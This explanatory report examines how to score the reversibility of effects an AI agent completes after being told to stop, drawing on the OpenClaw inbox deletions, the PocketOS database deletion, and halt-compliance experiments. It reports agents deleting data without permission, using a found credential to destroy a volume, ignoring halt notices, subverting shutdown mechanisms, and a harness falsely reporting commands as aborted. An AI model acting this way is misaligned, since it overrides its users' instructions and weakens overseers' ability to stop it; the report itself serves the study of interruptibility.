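# Scoring the reversibility of what an AI agent completes after a stop signal

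## What can still happen after an agent is told to stop

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps and acts on other systems along the way. It may edit files, run commands, send email, make payments or release new versions of software. People interrupt agents fairly often. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) counted 40 stretches of work in one person's logs that the person had stopped and 320 that ran to completion. A stop signal is any instruction or mechanism meant to end an agent's activity, such as a typed message, a button, a killed process or a revoked credential (the password or digital key that lets the agent use an account).

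Some of an agent's work usually continues or takes effect after a stop signal. An email sent a second earlier still arrives, and a payment still clears. In February 2026 an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw kept deleting a user's emails after the user had typed instructions to stop. How much these late effects matter depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo them. No published metric appears to weight what an agent completes after a stop signal by how reversible it is, and "halt completeness", a natural name for such a measure, is not an established term. Such a score therefore has to be assembled from parts that researchers published for other purposes.

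### How an agent's text becomes an action

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the task and the conversation so far, carries out any actions requested in the reply, returns the results to the model, and repeats this cycle until the work is done. Each request for an action is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool ("send email", "run command") and fills in the details. Before running a call, the harness checks whether it is allowed, sometimes by asking a person for approval.

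Many tool calls also need an outside service. The harness passes an email to a mail service or a payment to a bank, which finishes the job on its own computers and schedule. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) draws a legal point from this arrangement. A model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account has to send it. A model's statement that it will not shut down likewise has no effect until a program acts on it. Ordinary measures against the program, such as closing its account or cutting its connection, work whatever the model writes.

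The same arrangement makes stopping hard, because each layer can hold work that the layer above has already handed over.

### The path of one stop signal

Suppose a small company's agent emails payment reminders to customers and deletes old invoices from a shared folder. The owner notices wrong amounts in the reminders and presses Stop. At that moment the model is halfway through a reply, one tool call is waiting in the harness, and a delete command is running. The mail service has accepted a reminder but not yet delivered it. A helper agent that the first one started is working through the other half of the customer list.

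What happens after a stop signal depends first on the signal's form. A button press or keystroke goes to the harness, but a typed message may go to the model as part of the conversation. Joshi notes that some harnesses hold new messages until the current stretch of work is over. Those harnesses will also hold a typed "stop" unless their designers let stop requests bypass the queue.

A stop is easy to carry out while the model is still writing a reply. When Joshi tested this on Crewroom, a desktop harness Joshi built, the work ended immediately, though Joshi tried it only once. A tool call that is waiting to run may still go ahead. If the harness checks for a stop signal only once per cycle, a tool can start between two checks; checking before every tool start prevents this. A call awaiting approval can also run after the stop if the harness leaves the approval question on the screen and someone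 clicks "Allow".

A command that is already running is a separate process on the computer, so it can keep running after the agent is told to stop. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program, four seconds into a thirty-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept going and finished making its changes. No new request went to the model, so the stop did work in the sense that the agent made no further decisions. When Joshi instead killed the whole harness abruptly, the running command ended too, again in all three runs.

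These runs come from a single private harness that used scripted replies instead of a real model, and the builder was the only assessor. They show that the failure occurs, but not how common it is. The false report still deserves attention in its own right, because an owner who reads "aborted" has no reason to look for the damage while it can still be repaired.

Once the mail service has accepted the reminder, the owner has no process left to kill. Revoking the agent's credential blocks the next reminder but does not usually recall the one already on its way. Only a further request to the service can do that, and only if the service offers cancellation. The helper needs its own stop signal. Joshi's rule is that stopping a conversation also stops its helpers, and Crewroom passed the test for that rule. In a harness without it, the helper keeps sending wrong amounts to the other half of the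 customer list.

Perez maps the same problem at a larger scale, with six sites at which someone can halt a running agent:

- Stopping the model from producing output leaves the instructions it has already issued.
- Cutting access to one tool leaves the program free to retry or to find another route.
- Shutting down the server that runs the program does not prevent a restart elsewhere.
- Stopping the servers that run the model leaves the program running, with its tool calls under way.
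- Withholding the processors underneath is a power that no law now in force covers.
- Cutting the electricity may destroy the logs that would show what happened.

Different firms usually control these sites, so the person who wants the agent stopped may hold only one of the switches.

### Effects, and three ways they can end

An effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent's own reasoning, such as a changed file or a delivered message. An in-flight action is one that has started but not finished when the stop signal arrives. A post-stop effect is an effect that is completed after the signal, whether its action began before or after it. The accepted reminder produces a post-stop effect from an in-flight action. A call that the harness's check fails to block can also produce one, though that action begins after the signal. Reminders that customers received before the owner pressed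 Stop are not post-stop effects, even if the amounts in them were wrong.

Stop latency is the time from the stop signal to the agent's last action. Halt completeness is how fully the stop prevented the effects that were still to come. A short latency doesn't guarantee a complete halt, because effects can arrive after the last action. Suppose twenty reminders were still to go out when the owner pressed Stop, the agent made its last call two seconds later, and two reminders arrived in the following minute. The stop latency is two seconds. By a simple count, halt completeness is 90 per cent, because the stop prevented eighteen of the twenty reminders. This calculation depends on knowing that twenty were still to go, which in practice requires a control run of the same task without a stop signal.

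A plain count leaves out what happens to the two reminders that got through. An effect is restorable if someone can put the earlier state back exactly. It is compensable if a further action can make it good to an acceptable degree at a bounded cost, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible. The same everyday action can fall under any of these headings, depending on the circumstances:

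| Action | Restorable | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The message is still in a delayed-send queue, and the sender cancels it | A customer receives a wrong meeting time, and a second message corrects it | An outsider has read a confidential price list |
| Payment | The transfer is due tomorrow, and the payer cancels it today | A shop refunds a mistaken charge and bears the fee | The money went to a fraudster who has already spent it |
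| Deployment of new software | Engineers return to the old version before anyone has used the new one | The new version issued some wrong invoices, and the company reissues them | The new version displayed customers' private records to strangers |
| Deletion | The file is in the recycle bin | Staff rebuild a lost report from its source data in an afternoon | The command overwrote the only copy of a photograph |

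The name of a tool is thus a poor guide to whether its effect can be reversed, since a "delete" can often be undone and a harmless-sounding "send" can be the worst entry in the table. Reversibility also depends on time. The delayed email is restorable for perhaps thirty seconds, and after that the sender can only apologise. The period in which someone can still reverse an effect is its undo window, and a slow or misreported stop uses it up.

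### What official texts include in a stop

The best-known legal provision on stopping AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed to allow human oversight. Point (4)(e), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the ability to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. Perez points out that what counts as a safe state for an agent depends on which of the six sites someone stopped and what they preserved at each step. Perez found no legal instrument that deals with either factor.

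The phrase "safe state" makes more sense in older industries. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release operators want to avoid, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a known safe condition. For agents, according to Perez, a clean stop similarly has to close every task already scheduled and every instruction already sent. On that reading, a system has not reached a safe state if its model has stopped but queued payments are still going out to the banking network. The wording also supports a narrower reading, on which the system has reached a safe state because it is itself at rest.

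Article 14 does mention reversal, in point (4)(d), which covers the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a system. That language suits a system that recommends refusing a loan, where a bank employee can overrule the recommendation before anything happens. It fits an agent less well, because the agent may already have sent an email by the time a person looks at the output. The text also does not tie reversal to the halt in point (4)(e), so a provider could satisfy that point, taken alone, with a working stop button and no means of undoing anything. These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

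A wider definition, which makes reversal part of the stop itself, came out of a scientific meeting on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes, worked on the report that followed in July. Its eighth principle for managing agents is interruptibility, which means that the people in charge of an agent can safely pause, stop or redirect it and undo what it has done "at any point", and that the agent cannot interfere with these controls. Under the guidance, developers build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning, and deployers decide when to use it. Whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, must halt the agent and also revert its effects when necessary.

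The assignment makes sense for a changed file but less so for a delivered email, because a cloud company that hosts an agent can restore the agent's disk from a copy but can't delete a message from a stranger's inbox. The contributors note that an agent's actions may be irreversible, so the ability to reverse them "at any point" is an aim that no system could fully achieve.

Perez calls this remainder the "blind spot of stop". It consists of effects that an agent has already produced outside its own execution environment, which no interruption at any site can undo. They include sent messages, placed orders, payments and changed records, even records in a system that the agent's deployer owns. The blind spot covers more than post-stop effects, because it includes everything the agent finished before anyone tried to stop it. Perez proposes delaying the point at which selected actions become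 final. The law could require an interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect, which would create an undo window where the technology does not supply one. A bank would hold a transfer before settlement, a deletion would stay recoverable for a time, and a message would wait for release. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where delay is itself dangerous.

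Little binding law covers this yet. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation; the rest apply to a service or its use. The forty include technical standards and company policies that have no legal force, so the ratio somewhat understates how much legislatures have done. More importantly, none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

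The available records of real stops are no more detailed. Perez also coded 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. For the rest, the coding records the mechanism that stopped the system, such as a court order or a technical control, so a stop that came before most of the harm can have the same code as one that came after it.

Counting post-stop effects would be an improvement on that, but it leaves open whether a measure of how complete a stop was should

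 treat reversible and irreversible effects alike. Suppose two agents each complete exactly one more action, two seconds after the signal. One moves a folder to the recycle bin, and its owner drags the folder back. The other emails a list of patients to a stranger, who reads it. The argument for giving both agents the same score is that each kept working after a person had withdrawn permission, and a lighter penalty for the folder could excuse a harness that keeps running after stop signals as long as its deletions are reversible. The argument against is that people stop agents mainly to prevent harm, and the folder's owner lost nothing, while the patients permanently lost their privacy.

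## The OpenClaw inbox deletions of February 2026

One real incident resembles the case of the folder in the recycle bin. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw as a personal assistant on a Mac mini and gave it instructions from her phone. In February 2026 the agent removed hundreds of emails from her inbox without permission, some of them after she had told it to stop.

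### From the instruction to the killed processes

Yue first tried the agent for some weeks on a small "toy" inbox. On her real inbox, she asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes these instructions from her posts.

The model then lost that instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As a conversation approaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The full conversation stays on disk, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, but the model works from the summary. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction.

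One of her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, covers the next few minutes. The agent was running terminal commands that searched the inbox and moved messages to the trash. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. One command, labelled a "nuclear option" in a comment, was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. In the order Landymore gives in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, that command came before her first objection, and another, with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", came after her second.

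Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. She then asked the agent about her instruction, and it replied that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her a plan. It added that it had saved a rule against doing so in a memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in that file survives compaction. The original instruction would therefore have been safer there than in the chat.

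Compaction may be only part of the explanation. Yue had asked for suggestions, so losing the instruction to wait does not by itself explain the deletions. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts, and it may have carried that job over. Another user suspected that standing instructions to be proactive were involved. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find beforehand. She wrote that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out. The agent later said it remembered the instruction, but this is weak evidence against her account because her question had just repeated the instruction.

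### Why the typed messages did not work

OpenClaw's harness treated certain phrases as commands to abort a run, but only when the phrase was the whole message. Another user told Yue afterwards that "stop" was one of them. PC Gamer (2026) noted that she had tried variations but never that word on its own. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and an exact match for "do not do that" in version 2026.2.24, which is numbered for the day after her post. The release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of punctuation the harness would now accept, so the change looks like a direct response to the incident. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of Yue's phrases.

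A message that matched nothing on the list went into the conversation like any other, and the model may not have received it immediately. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from early 2026, kept by the offshoot project openskynet, OpenClaw by default held new messages until a run was over. If Yue's installation used this default, the model did not receive any of her objections while it was deleting, so it did not ignore them. It is unclear which setting she used. Better training could help if the model read "stop" and carried on, but not if the harness held the message back. One incident also cannot show how often agents obey a typed stop, which researchers have measured in experiments.

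Even a recognised stop phrase might not have stopped every process. Under OpenClaw's current instructions, a user has to ask separately to end a background process that the agent started. Joshi found a similar gap in Crewroom, where a command kept running after the stop. The comment about looping in Yue's screenshot belonged to a terminal command. If the loop ran inside that command, a single action already in progress could have kept trashing messages without any further decision by the model.

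### What the evidence leaves out

The public evidence consists of Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. The posts quoted in the press give no exact count of deleted emails. The agent's reply mentioned "hundreds", which became "over 200" in Çıtak (2026). In March, the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that Yue's agent had "deleted her entire inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). That overstates what the screenshot shows, since its commands targeted only old messages and the "nuclear option" exempted those on the keep list. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Summer Yue*, understates the event, recording only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

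The total number of messages removed is not enough to score this stop. The missing facts include how many the agent removed before 6:01, how many it removed between then and when the processes were killed, and how many it would have removed if nobody had intervened. It is also unknown how many it archived rather than trashed, and whether Yue got them all back.

The choice of starting point could change the result substantially. Suppose the agent would have removed 400 messages without any stop, had removed 100 when the message "Do not do that" was sent at 6:01, and had removed 300 when the processes were killed. If the count starts at the message, the stop prevented 100 of the 300 remaining removals, so halt completeness by a simple count is 33 per cent. If it starts when the processes were killed, halt completeness is 100 per cent, because the agent removed nothing after that. The lower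 figure is correct because a typed message counts as a stop signal even if the harness fails to act on it, and the 200 removals in between are therefore post-stop effects.

### Archived, trashed and permanently deleted

Those 200 removals could take the owner a few minutes to undo or do lasting damage, depending on what the agent did with the messages. Archiving in Gmail takes a message out of the inbox but keeps it in the account, and the owner can move it back at any time. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, a trashed message stays in the trash for 30 days, during which the owner can move it out. Gmail then deletes it permanently. Anyone with access to the account can permanently delete the message sooner by choosing "Delete forever" or emptying the trash.

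If an account belongs to an organisation, an administrator can still restore messages for 25 days after they are permanently deleted, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. This is slower and less precise than moving a message out of the trash. The administrator selects a range of dates rather than individual messages, so emails that the user meant to delete may also come back. Restored messages can take several days to appear, and deleted drafts and labels do not return. After the 25 days, a copy may remain in Google Vault, where organisations retain mail under rules they set. Vault users can search for and export that mail, but they cannot restore it directly to the account.

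The table applies these periods to 200 messages that an agent removes after a stop signal.

| What the agent did | Owner notices the same evening | Owner notices after 40 days | Owner notices after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived the messages | Moves them back within minutes | Moves them back within minutes | Moves them back within minutes |
| Trashed them in a personal account | Moves them back within minutes | Permanent loss | Permanent loss |
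| Trashed them in an organisation's account | Moves them back within minutes | An administrator can restore them, perhaps over several days | Only copies in Vault remain, if there are any |
| Permanently deleted them in a personal account | Permanent loss | Permanent loss | Permanent loss |
| Permanently deleted them in an organisation's account | An administrator can restore them, perhaps over several days | Only copies in Vault remain, if there are any | Only copies in Vault remain, if there are any |

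The plain count is 200 in every cell. Yue's case probably belongs in the first column, near the top. The commands in her screenshot targeted Gmail, the commands and the agent's reply both referred to trashing, and she was watching at the time. So she could have moved the messages back that evening, and had about a month to do it.

Even then, restoring the inbox exactly requires knowing which messages to move. The trash may also hold emails that the owner deleted on purpose, and the archive may hold years of old mail. The owner could use a log of the agent's commands to tell its removals from their own. Without one, the owner has to sort through hundreds of messages by hand and may miss some.

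The owner of an inbox may also not notice an agent's action in time to prevent harm, and archiving, the mildest of these actions, may be the easiest to overlook. If an agent archives an unpaid invoice, the invoice stays in the account for years, but the owner may not think of it until a late fee arrives, and moving the invoice back to the inbox does not cancel the fee.

An action completed after the stop signal can also make earlier effects worse. Suppose an agent trashes 300 messages before the signal and empties the trash just after it. In a personal account, emptying the trash makes all 300 restorable deletions permanent. A count of post-stop actions would record only one, and a score based only on messages removed after the signal would miss most of the damage.

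### A deletion that only looked permanent

The first judgement about whether data is lost can also be wrong. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. This was not a post-stop case, because no one sent a stop signal. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds, so there would hardly have been time to send one.

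Cursor, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. On the user's machine, it found a key to PocketOS's account with the hosting company Railway and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that this also deleted "all volume-level backups", as quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Three months of reservations appeared to be gone. Railway's first messages suggested that it could recover neither the database nor the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

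About two days later Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. Crane could not see those copies, and recovering his data depended on what another company had stored and was willing to retrieve.

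A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its request through Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

On the day of Crane's first post, a grader would have called the deletion irreversible, as the agent did when Crane asked it to explain, but two days later would have had to call the data restorable. Each grade therefore needs a date, and an early one should stay open to correction. Recovering the data did not make the whole incident reversible. Restoring an older copy can overwrite what people have entered since, and PocketOS had already been out of service for 30 hours, leaving rental businesses without access to their customer records and bookings.

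## Experiments that stop agents in the middle of a task

Yue's screenshots do not show whether the model ignored her messages or never received them. An experimenter can answer this kind of question by choosing when and by which route a stop signal arrives, and by running the same task without one. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) did this with agents that were checking a server's health.

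### A halt during a server health check

The agents worked over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. Each had to report the server's disk usage, memory, load and busiest processes, and then write a summary. The agents could choose their own commands, but the tool accepted only those that read from the server without changing anything. The task took about four steps.

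Munirathinam sent agents a halt notice after their first or second command, telling automated agents to issue no further commands, report what they had done and why they had stopped, and return control to the operator. The notice appeared below the requested figures at the end of the command's output in half of these runs, and as a message in the conversation in the other half. There were 20 runs by each route and 20 control runs with no halt, divided between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

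A run counted as stopped only if the agent issued no commands after the notice, and none of the 40 runs met that test. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands each, essentially the rest of the health check. All 20 control runs also finished the job, so the notice made no visible difference to how much of the work got done.

The route did affect whether the agents mentioned the notice in their final messages. None of the 20 messages did when the notice was in the command output, compared with all 20 when it was in the conversation, some of which apologized for having carried on. Moving a halt into the conversation therefore keeps agents from overlooking it, but these two models kept working even when they had plainly read it.

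Counting the mentions was error-prone. Munirathinam's first keyword list included "recuse", which was also part of the name of the account the agents logged in with. The mistake came to light when that name appeared in a listing of the server's processes and was counted as an acknowledgement in a control run, where there was no halt to acknowledge.

Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the output of the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs, or 80 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 56 to 94), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20. Gemini mentioned the halt in 19 runs, so in at least three it mentioned it but kept going.

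Munirathinam attributes the disobedience mainly to a drive to finish the task, but concedes that an agent with two harmless commands left may be wrapping up rather than defying anyone. But the published rules for the halt notice allow only the minimal step needed to reach a safe state, and an unfinished task is not a reason to continue. A model also has a good reason to distrust orders that appear in command output, because attackers plant instructions there.

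When the server showed a request at login for automated agents to leave, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs without issuing a command, and GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20. This is the easiest kind of stop to get right because an agent that withdraws at login has no actions in progress.

### Stopping the program instead of asking the model

Munirathinam then enforced the stop in the harness instead of relying on the model. A small piece of code inspected every tool result and ended the agent's cycle of requests and actions as soon as it found the halt marker, before the model got another turn. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, and the code never triggered in 60 runs without a halt. Without this code, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task. Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 runs.

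The perfect score follows from the design, as Munirathinam says, since the code has no way to continue once the marker arrives. The test confirmed that this worked with six real models and their different ways of calling tools. The code reads a result only after the command that produced it has returned, so it can prevent the next action but cannot interrupt one that is still running. It also cannot stop anything the agent started outside this cycle of commands and results.

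In the runs that relied on the models' cooperation, the agents took 195 actions after the halt, an average of 1.6 per run. The tools were simulated, so these actions harmed nothing, although Munirathinam calls them the concrete harm that a reliable stop prevents. The count is a good measure of how much the agents disobeyed, but whether the actions would have done damage depends on what the same calls would do on a real system.

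### Newer models usually stop when asked

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the result of 0 of 40 should not be taken to describe current agents. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test of seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a request to shut down, and observed how a model replied. They used 150 tasks and recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models were told in advance who was entitled to stop them, and could have the request's digital signature checked before deciding.

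The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests built on software bugs, 3.6 per cent of those built on command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent of those built on real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, had the highest failure rate, at 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

The signature check accounts for a good part of this. In an earlier round of 4,200 tests, the request arrived as plain text that the models could not verify, and about 12 per cent of replies failed to comply. Fable 5 failed in 23 per cent, compared with none on the command-line tasks with the signature check. Qwen's failure rate was also higher without the check, at 47.5 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Sol's was only 3.7 per cent. That round is the fairer comparison with Munirathinam's health check, where the agents could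 not verify the halt either, and it still suggests a large improvement in OpenAI's models. The comparison is loose, because Biyani and colleagues examine a model's immediate response to a request, while Munirathinam let each agent work to the end.

In 77 per cent of the failures in the unverified round, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay. The wording of the request also mattered. On the command-line tasks, models disregarded 31.1 per cent of requests that gave a nearly exhausted budget as the reason, but only 3.1 per cent of those that announced an emergency halt by a human overseer. In the main tests, one model, Kimi K3, answered a budget request with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A stop signal of that kind could lead a model to change files sooner.

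A high rate of obedience has a drawback if the agent stops for anyone, because a stranger who can edit one of its files can then make it abandon a job halfway. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during a task, where the correct response is to ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

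Biyani and colleagues block every task command a model proposes after the stop request, which is the main limitation for scoring late effects. None of the commands takes effect, and a proposal to list a folder counts the same as a proposal to overwrite one. Sorting the proposed commands by what they would have changed would at least show how often the disobedience was dangerous.

### Obedience and effects need separate numbers

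The health check has the same blind spot, but it is easier to see there. The agents disobeyed completely, but every extra command only read information, so they changed almost nothing on the server. The result would still have been 0 of 40 if the remaining steps had been deletions.

Joshi's test of Crewroom had the opposite problem, because the thirty-second command kept running after the stop. All three runs still count as perfect stops under Munirathinam's criterion, which requires only that the agent issue no further command.

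The two tests give nearly opposite results when obedience and halt completeness stand side by side:

| Test | Runs in which no new action began after the stop | Late changes that the stop prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam's health check with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 40 | There were none to prevent |
| Joshi's thirty-second command | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Halt completeness, measured by a simple count, is zero per cent for Joshi's runs, because each had one change left to make and the stop did not prevent it. The measure is undefined for the health check, because the control runs were also read-only and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Reporting 100 per cent would give a perfect score to agents that ignored every halt, and reporting zero would suggest damage that never occurred. A test of effects therefore needs a task that changes something.

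Crewroom's records would have misled anyone who relied on them for the second column. After the interrupted command finished, the program closed with the exit code that conventionally signals success. Joshi found a similar fault with time limits. In one run, a command with a three-second limit was reported as "timed out" but went on to finish its work, holding up the harness for 45 seconds. The abrupt kill produced a more accurate record. When Joshi resumed the session, the harness reported to the model that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. A grader should inspect the files, accounts or messages themselves, because the harness's report may be wrong in the cases that matter.

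Joshi tested one private program, but documentation for widely used software describes similar gaps. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain the damage when one agent in a group goes wrong, surveys what happens to unfinished work when someone cancels it. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, cancelling a run interrupts some tools at their next pause but leaves others running. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Another toolkit, CrewAI, has limits on time and repetitions but no stop command.

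The health check is a reason to score obedience as well as effects, even though people stop agents to prevent harm. The agents ignored 40 halts out of 40, which a score based only on effects would miss, and an operator would want to know this before giving them permission to delete files. It is less certain how well the result predicts what they would do with that permission, because Munirathinam did not test the same models with destructive steps remaining, and they might treat a deletion more carefully than a memory reading. Scoring the two separately also helps identify the right repair. Poor obedience calls for better training or for a harness that ends the cycle itself, while Joshi's fault calls for a harness that also kills the running command.

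Killing the command also has a drawback, because partial work is lost. If the command is moving files between two folders, an abrupt end may leave some in each, which the owner may find harder to sort out than a completed move. Counting such a stop as fully successful because the command did not finish would also be a mistake.

Read-only commands are not always harmless either. The output of each command goes to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. Disclosing disk usage figures matters little, but an agent that keeps opening patient records after a halt irreversibly discloses private information, even if it changes no files. A grader who assumes every read-only command is harmless would miss this disclosure.

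### What other evaluations count as a failed stop

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on the changes they make after a stop signal. Its 1,072 simulated scenarios include 67 on "interruption failure", set in workflows such as medication dispensing, drone inspection and warehouse transport. The agent receives an explicit stop signal before a pending operation, and another AI model, playing a person under pressure, urges it to finish anyway. After the stop, the agent may still look things up, cancel queued work, save its progress and report its status. It fails if it carries out a queued change, publishes results or resumes without permission.

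This criterion can change whether an agent passes. GPT-4o-mini never stopped in the health check, but a judge model labelled it unsafe in only 7.5 per cent of the interruption episodes. Under that judge, the twelve models averaged 12.3 per cent, ranging from zero for three models to 91 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The definition cannot explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differed and the agents in the interruption episodes had tools made for pausing and cancelling. Still, most of Munirathinam's runs would arguably pass, because the agents only looked things up. The runs in which they acknowledged the halt are harder to classify, since Jia and colleagues list acknowledging a pause while still calling tools as risky behaviour.

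Each call to the study's simulated tools, including any made after the stop signal, records a risk level and whether the call changed the simulated system. But an episode's final label is only "safe" or "unsafe", so an agent that dispenses a medicine after the stop gets the same label as one that posts a premature status update. Neither the record nor the label shows whether anyone could reverse the change. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. In a sample from all the risk categories, human annotators agreed with the study's main judge model 78 per cent of the time.

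*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces *InterruptBench*, a benchmark of 165 web tasks that include shopping, forum posts and work on shared code. By default, the user interrupts when the agent is about 60 per cent of the way through, to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. The user never orders a full stop, so the benchmark is less relevant here than its name suggests. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfies the final request within a given number of actions after the interruption. When users added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in roughly half the tasks within ten actions and in about 55 per cent within thirty.

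That score does not measure what the agent changed along the way. Suppose an agent posts a notice in the wrong forum, receives the correction and posts it again in the right one. If the check covers only the second post, the task counts as a success even though the first post is still up. Zou and colleagues' design would still suit a test of late effects, because they number the agent's actions from the moment of interruption and compare each interrupted run with an uninterrupted one.

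Other experiments test whether agents sabotage the stop itself. Munirathinam reports that Schlatter and colleagues warned agents that their computer would shut down before they could finish, and that several models subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. This sabotage is itself a change to the system. A sabotage rate counts that change but not whatever the agent does with the extra time.

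*Airlock* comes closest to the missing measurement because it counts effects that occur after an alert. In a stress test with 63 agents under three arrangements, the counts of effects marked as tainted were 9, 59 and 11. The main figure for decision time stayed between 0.40 and 0.45 seconds, so a fast response did not guarantee a low count. Each effect adds one to the count, whether it is easy or impossible to undo.

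## Sagas and compensating transactions, with payments as the example

Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied how to undo half-finished work, because database jobs routinely stop partway. Their best-known method for long jobs is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in *SAGAS* (1987) to replace very long transactions.

### Splitting a long job into steps

A database transaction is a group of changes of which either all take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, for example, money has to leave one account and reach the other as a single event. The database locks both accounts until the transfer ends, so nobody sees the money missing from both, and it restores the old values if anything fails before then.

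Locks do little harm when transactions take a fraction of a second, but a transaction that runs for hours holds up every shorter one that needs the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem set out to solve this problem. It is harder for an agent booking a trip, because the records belong to an airline, a bank and a hotel, and none of them will keep its records locked until the agent has finished with the other two.

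A saga divides the long job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step is a short transaction that finishes by itself and releases its locks, so other people's transactions can run between the steps. The designer pairs each step with a compensating action (C₁ for T₁, and so on), which runs later to cancel the meaning of the step without erasing that it happened. The system then guarantees one of two sequences. If all goes well, it runs

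T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

and if the saga breaks off after step Tⱼ, it runs

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

A three-step saga that fails at T₃ therefore runs C₂ and then C₁. It never runs C₃, because a saga that has completed its last step has succeeded, so the guarantee needs only C₁ to Cₙ₋₁.

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps usually build on earlier ones. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of an online bookshop that takes a book out of stock, packs it while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If no courier is available, the shop unpacks the book and refunds the customer, and only then adds the book back to its stock count. If the unpacking fails, raising the count would be wrong, because the book is still in a parcel.

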